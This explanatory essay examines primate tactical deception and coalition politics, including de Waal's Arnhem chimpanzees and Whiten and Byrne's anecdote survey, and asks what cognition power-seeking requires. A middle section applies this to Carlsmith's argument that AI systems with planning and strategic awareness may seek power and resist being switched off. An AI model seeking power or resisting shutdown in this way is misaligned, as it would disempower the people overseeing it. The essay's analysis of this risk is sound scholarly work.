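# Deception and coalitions in primates: how much cognition does seeking power require?

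## What does it mean to ask how much cognition power-seeking needs?

Many monkeys and apes spend years in groups whose members know one another as individuals. They compete for food and mates, often by social means such as threatening, grooming, taking sides in each other's fights and occasionally misleading one another. Primatologists have long disagreed about how much an animal must understand to do these things. The question also matters for artificial intelligence, because one prominent argument that advanced AI systems may seek power starts from assumptions about the kind of mind that would do so.

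An episode from the chimpanzee colony at Arnhem in the Netherlands shows the difficulty. The primatologist Frans de Waal watched a male named Dandy court a female while looking around restlessly for other males. A male chimpanzee starts courting by sitting with his legs apart so that his erection shows. Dandy was doing this when Luit, an older male, came round a corner, and Dandy at once dropped his hands over his penis. Perhaps he understood that Luit could see him and would recognise a courtship, and that his hands would block Luit's view. Or perhaps older males had attacked him in the past and he had learned to cover himself when one appeared. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, reprint the observation and judge it insufficient to rule out a rule as simple as "put hand in front of penis".

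### Power, rank and deception

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance that one party to a relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. Watts (2010), in *Dominance, Power, and Politics in Nonhuman and Human Primates*, applies this idea to animals and divides power into dominance and leverage. Dominance is based on force or the threat of it. One animal is dominant to another if it consistently wins their conflicts, and its dominance rank is its place in the group's order of who yields to whom. Leverage is control over something that another animal wants but cannot take by force, such as help in a fight.

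Voluntary help matters a great deal. A male baboon can sometimes take a fertile female from a higher-ranking male if a partner joins him, but he can't force the partner to join. A coalition is two or more individuals acting together against a third in a conflict. An alliance is a lasting partnership whose members repeatedly form coalitions.

Power-seeking here means behaviour that gains or keeps control over resources or over what others do, whether or not the animal understands that it has this effect. According to Watts, high-ranking animals of both sexes generally have more offspring, mostly because high rank gives females first access to food and males first access to mates. So natural selection can favour animals that strive for rank even if none of them understands why high rank helps them reproduce.

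Whiten and Byrne also define tactical deception without reference to understanding. The deceiver uses an act from its normal repertoire, rarely, outside the act's honest context. Another individual who knows the deceiver is likely to misread the act, and the deceiver gains. In their example, a baboon fleeing an attacker suddenly stood alert and scanned the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator or a neighbouring group. The pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase. "Tactical" distinguishes this flexible behaviour from camouflage and mimicry, which are permanent features of an animal. Hare and colleagues (2006) reserve the term "intentional deception" for an active attempt to manipulate what another individual experiences.

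### Four levels behind the same act

Dandy's gesture could come from at least four levels of cognition. The simplest is a fixed response, which biologists who study animal behaviour call a fixed action pattern. *Darwin's Legacy and the Study of Primate Visual Communication* (de Waal, 2003) describes this as a stereotyped movement that occurs in recognisable form in every member of a species and evolves as a wing or an ear does. On this reading, the sight of a dominant male triggers the covering movement, much as dust in the eye triggers a blink. This is improbable for most primate deception. Byrne's *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* points out that observers report deception only in certain individuals and that its form varies within a species, which a genetic programme would not easily explain.

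A learned behaviour rule needs a little more cognition. The animal links a cue it can observe to an action that has worked before, without attributing a mental state to anybody. If Luit once arrived and beat Dandy when Dandy sat exposed, but did nothing when Dandy's hands happened to be in his lap, Dandy could have learned to cover himself through ordinary reward and punishment (operant conditioning). Byrne thinks that most records of deception fit this pattern, provided that the animal already knows a lot about its companions and can learn a tactic in very few trials. Telling every group member apart, remembering their ranks and recalling who helped whom already takes considerable cognition, even if the animal attributes no thoughts to them.

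At the next level, the animal models others' relationships and perceptions. It may have some theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, knowing and believing to others. It may also have triadic awareness, the knowledge of how two other individuals relate to each other. Dandy would then cover himself because he understands that Luit can see the erection from where Luit stands.

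Whiten and Byrne offer a criterion for telling such a model from a set of separate rules. If the other monkey's eyes, head and body vary in many ways, and only where it is attending consistently predicts the first monkey's adjustments, then the first monkey represents attention. They reason that one representation of "he can see this" is simpler than a separate rule for every posture and angle. They quote two psychologists who had tested a chimpanzee and concluded that the ape must be a mentalist because it is "not intelligent enough to be a behaviorist". The argument has force only where the behaviour tracks attention through many variations, because one rule explains a single episode like Dandy's more simply.

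A second episode from Arnhem comes closer to meeting the criterion. Luit was courting a female when Nikkie, the top-ranking male, stood up about 50 metres away. Luit moved a few paces from the female and sat with his back to Nikkie. Nikkie approached with a heavy stone. Luit looked round at Nikkie, down at his own penis and back at Nikkie, and turned to face him only once the erection had gone. According to Whiten and Byrne, this checking shows that Luit was guided by what Nikkie could see. This is still only one observation, and a sceptic could explain it with a longer rule.

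The fourth level is a plan that treats power as a means. The animal represents what gaining or losing control would lead to, and acts for that reason. For example, Dandy might avoid provoking Luit today because he wants Luit's backing against a rival later, and he might want the rival out of the way because the winner mates more. Nothing in the episode suggests such a plan. If primates make such plans at all, we are more likely to find them in the long struggles over rank.

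A single animal can use different levels of the four for different behaviours, such as hiding by habit but choosing allies by calculation, so a higher level does not necessarily include the ones below it. The levels predict different behaviour, and an experiment can sometimes distinguish them.

*Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* (Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues, 2015) examines captive rhesus and long-tailed macaques, two monkey species in which lower-ranking males have reason to hide their matings from the top male. It lists six ways a mating might escape his notice. The mating may happen at the edge of the group, where low-ranking males tend to be anyway, which involves no deception. The pair may deliberately move away from him, mate near a solid object, or mate on the far side of one, and a monkey could learn any of these by trial and error. The other two strategies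 demand the most cognition. One is to hide the whole body while peeping out at the audience, which takes some grasp of what the audience can see. The other is to take a detour to the hiding place only when watched, which takes some grasp of what the audience would infer.

The researchers put screens in the enclosures and mostly moved them from place to place so that no monkey could learn one safe spot. Of 965 sexual interactions between females and males other than the top male, 14 took place near a screen: six on the hidden side and eight in view of the top male. But rhesus macaques of both sexes were significantly farther from him during sex than at other times. A learnable rule about distance is enough to explain that pattern. Macaques may still be able to tell what others see, since long-tailed macaques have given some evidence of visual perspective-taking in other tests. The monkeys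 in this study may not have needed that ability if keeping their distance was enough.

### Orders of intentionality

The philosopher Daniel Dennett provided a vocabulary for such comparisons in a 1983 paper, *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*. He meant it as an interim tool for researchers who did not want to ban talk of beliefs and desires but had no settled theory of how animal brains process information. The vocabulary sorts descriptions of behaviour by how deeply mental states are nested inside one another.

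A zero-order description contains no beliefs or desires. De Waal shows a baboon eating cactus with its lips drawn back from the spines, which a reflex fully explains. A first-order description attributes beliefs and desires to the animal, but none about minds. Byrne mentions a young monkey that sees an adult monopolising good food and screams; his higher-ranking mother rushes over, the adult leaves, and the youngster eats. In a first-order description, he wants the food and expects the scream to make the adult leave, but he need not think that his mother believes anything.

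That further thought would be second-order, meaning a belief or desire about someone else's mental state. Whiten and Byrne's example is a female hamadryas baboon who took 20 minutes to move about two metres to a spot behind a low rock. There she groomed a young male, which the leader of her unit often would not tolerate. From where he was resting, the leader could see her tail, her back and the top of her head, but not her hands or the young male. If she chose the spot so that he would not know what she was doing, she was thinking about his knowledge.

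At third order, one animal thinks about what another believes is in the first animal's mind. A gorilla walking along a narrow trail looked up and saw a clump of edible vine. She sat down and groomed herself intently, without glancing at the four animals behind her, until they had all passed. Then she climbed up and took the vine. Perhaps she realised that the others could tell from her gaze that she had noticed something. Whiten and Byrne classify the case as third-order but concede that the evidence is incomplete. She may have been reacting only to her companions' presence, regardless of what they could see.

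Dennett's orders and the four levels only partly overlap. A fixed response is zero-order, and attributing perceptions or beliefs to others is second-order or higher. But knowing that one male outranks another, which is triadic awareness, may not involve thinking about what anyone else thinks. Planning may not either. An animal that supports a rival's enemy today to control a feeding site next month could have only first-order states, wanting the site and believing that the fight will secure it. Depth of mind-reading and depth of strategy are separate, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

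### Where the social account of intelligence came from

By Byrne's account, most scholars before the 1980s thought intelligence was an adaptation to physical problems such as finding food, remembering safe places and, in the human line, making tools. They regarded complex societies as a by-product of intelligence. In 1953, however, Michael Chance and Allan Mead considered the manoeuvres of male baboons and suggested that social challenges might favour greater intelligence. Alison Jolly made a sharper case in 1966 from her fieldwork on lemurs, which were intensely social but seemed inept with objects. This was hard to reconcile with the view that technical intelligence had to come first, and she proposed that the complexity of social life had produced intelligence instead.

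The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey reached a similar view from the laboratory in his 1976 essay *The Social Function of Intellect*. He knew how well captive monkeys coped with experimenters' gadgets, but he could find nothing remotely as hard in their lives in the wild except dealing with one another.

De Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics* followed in 1982. It described the power struggles among the Arnhem males and used quotations from Machiavelli to explain the logic of their alliances. De Waal had been trained to avoid any talk of intentions or emotions in animals, and he recalls, in an account hosted by Emory University, feeling that he was risking his career. In 1988 Byrne and Whiten collected the earlier theoretical papers and a range of newer studies in *Machiavellian Intelligence*, and the name remained in use.

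The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is that the demands of competing and cooperating in social groups drove the evolution of primate intelligence. Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018) report in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of "Machiavellian Intelligence" Thirty Years On* that readers commonly miss that the hypothesis is as much about cooperation as trickery. They also note that Whiten and Byrne found three claims in Humphrey's essay: that social species have evolved cognitive adaptations for handling their social world, that social complexity selects for general intelligence, and that it selects for social cognition in particular. The last two are competing positions on whether social skill is a separate faculty.

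The hypothesis is about why intelligence evolved, not what each manoeuvre requires. Social life might have favoured better memory and faster learning for millions of years without any single deception or coalition needing insight. Byrne himself has come to a similar view, that good memory, perception and rapid learning can support most of the social complexity seen in animals.

### Why the question matters for AI

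In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) sets out the argument that makes this animal literature relevant to AI research. He defines power roughly as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment, so a capable agent with almost any goal has some reason to acquire it. He worries that people will build AI systems that recognize this, act on it and end up disempowering humanity.

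The systems that concern him have three properties. One is advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. The other two describe a kind of cognition.

A system engages in *agentic planning* if it makes plans and carries them out "in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world". Carlsmith's standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. Neither pulling a hand off a hot stove nor the operation of a thermostat counts. The system can run any algorithm, as long as it behaves enough like a planner that treating it as one gives the right predictions.

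An agentic planner has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with are broad and well-informed enough to show, reasonably accurately, what would follow from "gaining and maintaining different forms of power" over people or the real-world environment. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense but lacks strategic awareness, because its models cover only the game.

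Carlsmith's argument applies only to systems with agentic planning and strategic awareness, but he leaves open whether something could seek power without them. He sets aside agents that value power for its own sake. He also allows that someone might restate the argument in terms of how trained systems generalise, with less reliance on planning, though he thinks this would weaken it. Animals are among the cases he leaves open. A monkey may strive for rank because winning feels good, or because it follows a few rules that happen to raise its rank. Carlsmith remarks only that it is unclear how much world-modelling and planning lies behind many animal behaviours.

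### What an animal case can establish

An ability is necessary for a behaviour if nothing shows the behaviour without it, so one sound counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. If some monkey rises in rank by forming coalitions, with no representation of what rank will bring, then strategic awareness is not necessary for rising through coalitions. An AI system's lack of strategic awareness would then be less reassuring than it seems.

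An ability is sufficient for a behaviour if everything that has the ability shows the behaviour. Evidence that chimpanzees both read minds and deceive would not establish that mindreading is sufficient for deception. It would not establish that mindreading is necessary either, because chimpanzees could have the ability and still deceive out of habit. The long-tailed macaques are a possible small-scale counterexample to sufficiency, since they may well understand what others can see but hardly used the screens.

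An animal that seeks power without a given ability would show that the ability is not necessary, but such a case is hard to establish. An animal that fails a test for the ability may still have it, because the test may have been badly designed or the animal may not have cared. The behaviour being compared also has to be the same. "Hiding from a dominant male" covers both a macaque that keeps its distance and a chimpanzee that watches his line of sight, and an ability the macaque can do without may be essential against a cleverer opponent. Finally, an animal may seek power without planning because it evolved a desire for rank. An artificial system without that history would need another source for the behaviour, whether its training or its own reasoning.

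Evidence that an agent can plan and has strategic awareness is not enough to show that it will seek power. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* adds requirements about motives and incentives. The agent has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be worth having, and seeking power has to look better to it than its best alternative, given the odds of failure and what the attempt would involve. A low-ranking chimpanzee could know exactly what the top position would bring him and still not compete for it because he expects to lose the fight.

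## How do primates deceive one another, and what must a deceiver know?

Most people who have watched primates for years can tell a story like the one about Dandy's hands, but few used to publish such stories because a trick seen once is only an anecdote. Whiten and Byrne had several from the baboons they studied and suspected that their colleagues had many more, so in the 1980s they asked colleagues to share them.

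They sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, most of them chosen from the membership lists of the International Primatological Society. It gave their definition of tactical deception and used their baboon cases as examples. They added the few published cases they could find. They excluded cases of captive animals deceiving members of another species, because these raise separate problems. They included every other record submitted, 75 in all, even some they doubted.

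Reports were collected from many observers because if people who have never met describe the same trick in different groups, coincidence or a fanciful observer becomes a less likely explanation. But we can't use the collection to estimate how often primates deceive. It mostly contains successes, because people seldom write down the occasions when nothing happened. It also leans towards the cercopithecines, the large group of monkeys that includes baboons and macaques, whose researchers were sent 59 of the questionnaires.

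### Five kinds of trick

Whiten and Byrne sorted the records into five classes, divided into thirteen subclasses, by what the deceiver's act achieves. This classification does not establish what the deceiver thinks.

The first kind of deception is concealment, which can involve sounds as well as sights. When a female grooms a male gelada, a relative of the baboons, he gives a call that carries more than 100 metres. The primatologist Hans Kummer put a female and a low-ranking male in a side cage where the rest of their group could hear but not see them. When she groomed the male, he kept quiet. Robin Dunbar noticed that wild gelada pairs, which normally call after mating, were similarly silent when they mated secretly, though he put the total at only five or six instances of either kind.

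In distraction, the deceiver draws attention away from something. Jane Goodall was feeding bananas to a large group of chimpanzees, and one named Figan had got only a couple. He walked off, and the others followed him. Ten minutes later he came back alone and ate. Goodall thought this was a coincidence until he did it again and again.

Other deceivers create a false image of themselves. Yeroen, one of the Arnhem males, hurt his hand in a fight with Nikkie. For nearly a week, he hobbled pitifully whenever Nikkie could see him and walked normally once he was past Nikkie. Another male chimpanzee was sitting with his back to a challenger when he heard hooting and bared his teeth in a nervous grin. He pushed his lips back over his teeth with his fingers three times before the grin stopped appearing, and only then turned round to bluff back.

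A deceiver can also use a third animal as a tool. A young chacma baboon approached an adult female who was feeding, and screamed although she had not threatened it. The group's only adult male came running, the female retreated, and the youngster took over her food. The same thing happened two minutes later, and again five minutes after that, when the male chased her for 20 metres and jumped on her. This youngster appears in three of the records, and in all of them it screamed only when possible helpers were nearby but out of sight. Byrne's young monkey who screamed for his mother used the same tactic.

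Finally, the deceiver may deflect trouble onto a bystander. A five-year-old male Japanese macaque was eating wheat when the 24-year-old second-ranking male came within three metres of him. The younger male looked aside, barked at a female feeding nearby and chased her. The older male joined the chase, and the younger one went back to the wheat for another half minute. Yukimaru Sugiyama saw this type of behaviour more than 50 times in 27 years.

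Tricks with three participants may not be the cleverest, although they look it. In a commentary published with the article, Suzanne Chevalier-Skolnikoff compared the records with Jean Piaget's stages of infant development. She thought that using one animal to move another probably needed only an intermediate stage, at which a child learns by experiment to use one thing to affect another. She reserved the highest stage, at which a child solves a problem in the head before trying anything, for cases such as Figan's. She called these assignments tentative because an animal can arrive at the same trick by luck, experiment or insight.

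### One stare across a valley

A record from the baboons Whiten and Byrne studied shows that a single act can have many explanations. A nearly grown male, called ME, attacked a juvenile. The juvenile screamed and then chased him, still screaming, as baboons often do once they have won support. An adult male and several other adults came over the hill, grunting aggressively. ME saw them, stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley. The newcomers stopped and looked the same way, and did not threaten or attack him. The observers searched the valley with binoculars and found no predator or other baboons.

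ME may have been mistaken. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that a scent or a rustle could have alarmed him, in which case he misled the others without deceiving them. Observers can't settle this with binoculars, but they could if they repeatedly saw ME react to predators that weren't there, mainly when he was in trouble.

ME may have learned his trick through past reward. Suppose he was once running from an attacker, heard a real noise and stood up to look, and the attacker stopped too. Because this let him escape, he did it again the next time. The sociologist John Baldwin argued that one could build a testable history like this for every class in the collection, with each trick starting as an accident and improving with practice. Testing it for ME would require a record of his earlier behavior. Clumsy early attempts would support Baldwin, while a perfect first attempt with no lucky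 accident before it would count against him.

ME may have learned a more general rule about gaze, that baboons look where another baboon is looking and don't press an attack while they are looking elsewhere. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought this rule was enough to explain the trick. "Looking" could mean no more to ME than open eyes pointing in some direction. An animal with this rule could vary the trick, by staring from a sitting position or in another direction, without attributing mental states to others.

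If ME represented what his pursuers could see, he should start staring only when they could see him and stop if they turned their backs. He should also stare towards a distant, complicated scene rather than a nearby cliff face, where there is plainly nothing to look at. Whiten and Byrne asked observers to record such details.

Even these details might not be enough, because Bennett allowed that many animals could have a purely physical notion of a line of sight, based on closeness and the absence of obstacles. To get around this problem, Gordon Gallup suggested letting a low-ranking baboon find out for himself what a blindfold does, then putting him near scarce food with a blindfolded dominant male. The dominant's head would still point at the food with nothing between them, so a baboon who judged only by head direction and obstacles would leave the food alone. Only a baboon who connects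 the blindfold with not seeing should take it.

If ME intended to create a false belief, he wanted the others to believe that something dangerous was in the valley. Danto pointed out that ME must then believe that they will believe that he believes something is there. He should therefore take account of what they already think. If they had just crossed the valley and found it empty, he should look somewhere else or try another trick. He should also stop using the stare on an animal that had seen through it.

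*Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* also mentions that an animal might work out what it would do in the other's position without assuming anything about the other's state of mind. On this account, ME would know that he himself looks when another baboon stands up and stares, and would act on that.

The single observation of ME fits all of these readings. Whiten and Byrne said that every record of distraction by looking away is consistent with an animal that tracks the others' attention, but that none is conclusive. The rule about gaze requires nothing beyond what was observed, so it is the safest reading until somebody sees ME adjust his stare to his audience.

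### How good is a pile of anecdotes?

Shirley Strum watched a female olive baboon that liked meat. When a male who was reluctant to share killed an antelope, the female went over and began to groom him. He relaxed and leaned back, and she made off with the carcass. She may have planned the theft, or she may have been grooming him as she often did and taken the carcass when she saw a chance.

Whiten and Byrne proposed calculating the chance of coincidence in such cases from how often she grooms this male under the chin. If she does it in one minute out of every 1,000, the chance that she just happened to be doing it at the useful moment is 1 in 1,000.

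The figure of 1 in 1,000 applies to a minute chosen in advance, which this one was not. Suppose that fieldworkers watch a total of 1,000 minutes in which some animal could profit from such a coincidence. The chance of at least one coincidence is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and that is the minute someone writes down. Estimating the chance therefore requires both the number of opportunities and the base rate, and a survey of memorable incidents doesn't provide either.

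The sequel to Strum's record is more convincing than any such sum. The same male killed again, and the female groomed him again, but this time he kept a hand on the carcass. She stopped grooming and chased his favourite female. He hesitated, then went to defend his favourite, and the first female doubled back and took the meat. When grooming failed, she found another way to get it. Bennett takes the mark of acting on a purpose to be achieving one kind of result through many different movements in response to many different cues. The episode is good evidence that she wanted the meat and knew how the male would react, but much weaker evidence that she considered what he believed.

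In *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, Thomas argued that behavioural science should not use anecdotes at all, because observers can never be sure they have noticed everything that matters and because they build their conclusions into their descriptions. For example, de Waal wrote that Dandy and the female were courting "surreptitiously" and looking round to see whether other males were watching. Thomas asked how de Waal, having written that, could fail to see deception in what came next. Similarly, Stuart Altmann described female baboons that "pretend" to be interested in grooming a mother when they are really after her infant. Without the inference, the description is of a female who grooms a mother and then touches the infant.

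Whiten and Byrne answered that nobody can work this way, including Thomas. His suggestion that a baboon chase might be a game of follow-the-leader is also an inference about what the animals are trying to do. They added that an observer may miss relevant facts, but an experimenter can't be sure of having controlled every important variable either. This is a fair answer to a ban on all anecdotes, but it doesn't justify the word "surreptitiously", which assumes half of what the Dandy episode is supposed to demonstrate.

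Nicholas Humphrey, whose essay had helped to start this line of thought, raised the same worry about Dian Fossey's gorillas. Fossey wrote that a female gorilla on the trail "spies" a clump of vine before sitting down to groom. Humphrey asked how Fossey could tell that the gorilla had seen the vine, except from what the gorilla did afterwards. Whiten and Byrne replied that it was evidence enough that the gorilla waited near the vine and rushed straight to it once the others had gone.

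Humphrey was even more suspicious of Fossey's account of a gorilla who built six nests in 40 minutes, each a little closer to an infant that interested her. He had seen Fossey herself build nests to get close to gorillas. Whiten and Byrne replied that Fossey might have learned the trick from a gorilla. More usefully, they had also asked whether the gorilla in Fossey's account usually built six nests.

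Whiten and Byrne were wary of experiments because a long training history makes it hard to tell understanding from conditioning. Cecilia Heyes, an experimental psychologist, replied that wild animals have training histories too, and that nobody has recorded them. She wanted to separate how an animal acquired a behaviour from how flexibly it now uses it. Finding a behaviour that was both conditioned and as flexible as anything we would call thoughtful would be a discovery, since most people assume that flexible behaviour must have a special mental cause.

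They partly agreed, accepting that an animal might learn a trick by trial and error and later come to understand why it works. They still preferred natural settings, arguing that conditioning experiments teach if–then rules and so are especially likely to produce behaviour that looks clever but involves no insight. Heyes is right about the general point, though. Showing that ME once got lucky would not show that he now fails to understand what he is doing, since only his sensitivity to his audience is evidence about that.

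Daniel Dennett pointed out that decisive evidence of cunning is hard to get, because a trick that works once could be luck and one repeated many times looks like a habit. A clever deceiver facing clever victims would also use any one trick rarely, which makes its cunning hard to tell from chance. He advised looking for ploys that change in response to counterploys over a long period. Whiten and Byrne liked the idea of following one animal day after day for this purpose, as Strum had done with a baboon for a month.

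A few observations may show one primate countering another's deception. Frans Plooij, who studied the chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, saw a chimpanzee alone at a feeding site just as a remote control opened a metal box of bananas. A second chimpanzee appeared. The first quickly shut the box, walked off a few metres and sat down as if nothing had happened. The second left the clearing, hid behind a tree and peered out. When the first opened the box again, the second came back and took the bananas.

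Irwin Bernstein, another commentator, wondered why a dominant animal would hide when he could have opened the box himself. Plooij explained that the staff kept the boxes shut whenever two chimpanzees were present, to prevent fights. The second chimpanzee therefore needed the first to believe, or at least to behave as if, he was alone. This explains the hiding, but not whether the second chimpanzee was thinking about the first's beliefs or only about his behaviour, since knowing "go away and he will open it" would have been enough.

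Plooij also described a victim who seemed to take offence. A young chimpanzee named Pom kept grooming him, so he got rid of her by staring into the distance until she went off to look. She later came back, hit him on the head and ignored him for the rest of the day. Humphrey had suggested that an animal that understands deception should show something like moral outrage when it discovers a deception. Pom may have been outraged at being deceived, or just annoyed at finding nothing there.

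### Which primates deceive?

Chimpanzees appeared in nine of the thirteen subclasses of the 1988 collection and gorillas in two. Chimpanzees may be cleverer, or they may benefit more from deception, since their groups keep splitting and re-forming, while a gorilla lives in a small, stable family where a cheat has little to gain and is easily caught. The difference may also reflect how the animals were observed, because every chimpanzee record came from captive animals or from wild ones that people were feeding, which observers can watch closely and for long periods. The collection could not separate these explanations, and Whiten and Byrne did not claim that it could. Oddly, the cases in the four subclasses that involve a third party came from baboons and other monkeys, and none came from chimpanzees.

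Two experienced observers disagreed about whether chimpanzees or monkeys are the better deceivers. After six years with chimpanzees, de Waal looked just as hard for deception in rhesus monkeys, but he found little, and what he found was simple. The monkeys seemed to react at once, while a chimpanzee could hold back an impulse until it had found a solution. Strum, who knew baboons best, thought they deceived more often and more cleverly than chimpanzees. She also thought that being fed by people had made chimpanzee society artificially complicated and more like baboon society. Perhaps, as Whiten and Byrne suspected, each observer understood one species better than the other.

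In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates (1992)*, Byrne and Whiten used a larger catalogue covering all the major groups of primates and adjusted the counts for how much researchers had studied each group. Baboons and especially chimpanzees still had more records of deception than their share of study would predict. There were no records for the strepsirhines (lemurs, lorises and their relatives).

The kind of deception differed as well as the amount. Records implying that an animal attributed intentions to others were associated with the great apes, especially chimpanzees. Records implying only that an animal worked out what another could see were spread across monkeys and apes in general, much like deception itself. Byrne and Whiten linked these differences to life on the savannah and to a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, more than to any particular type of society.

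Adjusting for study effort accounts for the greater number of people watching chimpanzees, but not for what those people are inclined to see. That inclination matters most in judging whether a record "implies" the attribution of intentions. The difference in kind between ape and monkey deception is therefore less secure than the difference in amount.

The lack of reported deception in strepsirhines is also hard to interpret. In 1988 only three people who studied them had replied to the survey, and one of those suggested that ring-tailed lemurs lacked the intelligence to deceive. Yet other researchers had by then reported behaviour that seemed to meet the definition in birds and in mantis shrimps. If mantis shrimps can deceive, the lack of reports for lemurs is probably due to too few occasions or observers rather than too little intelligence. Zuberbühler and Byrne observe in *Social cognition*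 (2006) that deception usually requires little invention, since the animal uses a familiar act in a new setting.

### Deception by design

Experimenters, unlike collectors of anecdotes, can change one thing at a time. Emil Menzel did this in the early 1970s with a group of young chimpanzees in a one-acre field. In one comparison, a chimpanzee heading for a hidden pile of food wandered and took detours when accompanied by a companion that habitually took everything. When that companion was absent and the chimpanzee walked with one that only begged for a small share, it went directly to the food.

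The detours therefore depended on who was there, which rules out aimless wandering. They don't establish that the chimpanzee thought about what the thief knew, because an animal that has repeatedly lost its food after walking straight to it has reason enough to stop. Menzel was reluctant to infer more. He had set out to study "(zoological) geometry or mechanics", meaning how animals place themselves in relation to one another. He regarded deviousness as a matter of degree and doubted that sorting it into categories of deceit would explain more than a careful account of the movements.

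Guy Woodruff and David Premack gave chimpanzees a reason to mislead people. The ape knew where food was but couldn't reach it. One trainer would share the food on finding it, and another would keep it. Chimpanzees learned to give the selfish trainer misleading cues, but only after prolonged training. Dennett admired the effort but noted that the more carefully experimenters repeat a test, the longer the history of reward a behaviourist can cite to explain the result. Over many trials, an ape can learn the rule that pointing to the food wins it when one man is in the room and loses it when the other is.

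Hare and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty in 2006 by using behaviour that needed no training. Chimpanzees competing with a person for food chose to approach it by a route hidden from the person's view. They did so from the first trials, so they had not learned the habit during the experiment. They could still have learned it earlier in life by taking food out of sight of dominant animals. But such a habit would have to generalise to a new competitor, a new apparatus and new barriers, and the more widely it generalises, the more it resembles knowing what the other can see. The result gives no reason to think the chimpanzees planned to make the person believe something false, since staying out of sight was enough to get the food.

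An animal's failure in an experiment is no easier to interpret than its success. A pig-tailed macaque in a study by Silverman did not show a certain level of social insight, but the set-up may not have given it a proper opportunity to do so.

False alarm calls differ from hiding because the caller sends a false signal rather than withholding a true one. Akst (2009) reported on a field experiment by Brandon Wheeler in which capuchin monkeys gave predator alarm calls near food, which sent higher-ranking members of the troop running and left more for the caller. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, describe the calls as "functionally deceptive", meaning that they mislead others to the caller's benefit, with no claim about what the caller intends. A capuchin might call because calling has worked before, or because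 competing over food has agitated it, and the others would run in either case.

Robert Mitchell explained in a 1988 commentary why false alarm calls in particular might be common. A monkey may lose food by responding to a false alarm, but it may die if it ignores a real one, so listeners can't safely be very sceptical. Whiten and Byrne accepted the argument and removed from their definition the requirement that deceptive acts be infrequent.

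*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* presents a theoretical model in which deception persists in a population only if it works less well as it becomes more common. Scepticism seems to limit deception in this way among capuchins, which frequently ignore alarm calls given over food that others want.

Wheeler and Hammerschmidt consider two ways monkeys might discount false alarm calls. False calls may sound subtly different from real ones, and the monkeys may hear the difference. Or the monkeys may respond less to any alarm that comes while they are competing for food. Neither requires a listener to suspect the caller of lying.

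Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, filmed a free-ranging band in China at feeding time, using ten cameras arranged in a hexagon to identify each caller. They found evidence of deceptive alarms, most often from adult females. The other monkeys responded to alarms more often when competition for food was high, whereas capuchins respond less often, and the researchers found no direct evidence of any counter-strategy. False alarms can evidently benefit the caller even when caller and listener are not trying to outwit each other.

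## How do primates win and hold rank through coalitions?

A false alarm may win a capuchin a few mouthfuls of food, but high rank can bring benefits for years, and an animal that can't win it alone may win it with help. Struggles over rank can also last for months, so observers can study many actions by the same individuals rather than a single gesture.

### The Arnhem triangle

The best-known struggle took place in the Arnhem colony. *The Brutal Elimination of a Rival Among Captive Male Chimpanzees* (de Waal, 1986) follows three males there over six years. Yeroen was the oldest, Luit ranked second at the start, and Nikkie was much younger. They lived with a fourth adult male (Dandy), nine adult females and at least ten young on an island of nearly a hectare, and spent the winters in a heated hall.

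De Waal judged rank by the pant-grunt, a call that a chimpanzee gives while lowering its body and looking up at a dominant chimpanzee. In any pair, only one gives the call to the other, so it is a more consistent sign of rank than who wins a fight or gets to the food first.

Yeroen held the top, or alpha, position until the summer of 1976, when Luit stopped pant-grunting to him and began to challenge him with noisy displays. All the adult females helped Yeroen. Nikkie helped Luit by taking on the females, but he never attacked Yeroen. Yeroen sometimes dropped out of a tree during a confrontation and writhed on the ground, screaming. De Waal (1998) recalls in *At least Nixon kept his nuts* that Yeroen still watched who came to comfort him and went back to the fight if enough supporters gathered. After several months, Yeroen submitted to Luit, and later to Nikkie.

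Luit and Nikkie now competed every day to sit with Yeroen and groom him, each trying to keep the other away. About a year later Yeroen sided with Nikkie, and together they overthrew Luit, even though almost all the females supported him by then.

Nikkie became alpha but could not have kept the position without Yeroen, who gained matings from the arrangement. If Nikkie approached a female in oestrus (sexually receptive), Yeroen got Luit to help him against Nikkie, and if Luit approached her, Yeroen got Nikkie's help. During Nikkie's first year as alpha, Yeroen mated nearly twice as often as either Nikkie or Luit. He also received more pant-grunts from females and youngsters than Nikkie did. At the end of 1978, however, Luit and Nikkie stopped helping Yeroen against each other, and both then mated more than he did.

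On 4 July 1980 Luit climbed towards a female in a tree. Yeroen screamed at him and held out a hand to Nikkie for support, but Nikkie walked away. Yeroen jumped on Nikkie from behind and bit him in the back. Two nights later a fight in the males' sleeping cage left Yeroen and Nikkie with badly bitten fingers and toes, and Luit with one scratch. The next day Nikkie behaved as if he had lost, and Luit was alpha again.

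Luit did not seem to enjoy his rank. Over the next ten weeks he had only one of the 19 recorded matings. Yeroen kept trying to sit with Nikkie and screamed when Nikkie and Luit walked together. The keeper tried to house the males separately at night, but Luit and Yeroen each protested violently whenever the other got into a cage with Nikkie, and after about seven weeks the staff let the males choose. On the morning of 13 September they found Luit with deep wounds all over his body. He had lost several toes and both testicles, and he died that evening. Nikkie was unhurt and Yeroen had only superficial cuts.

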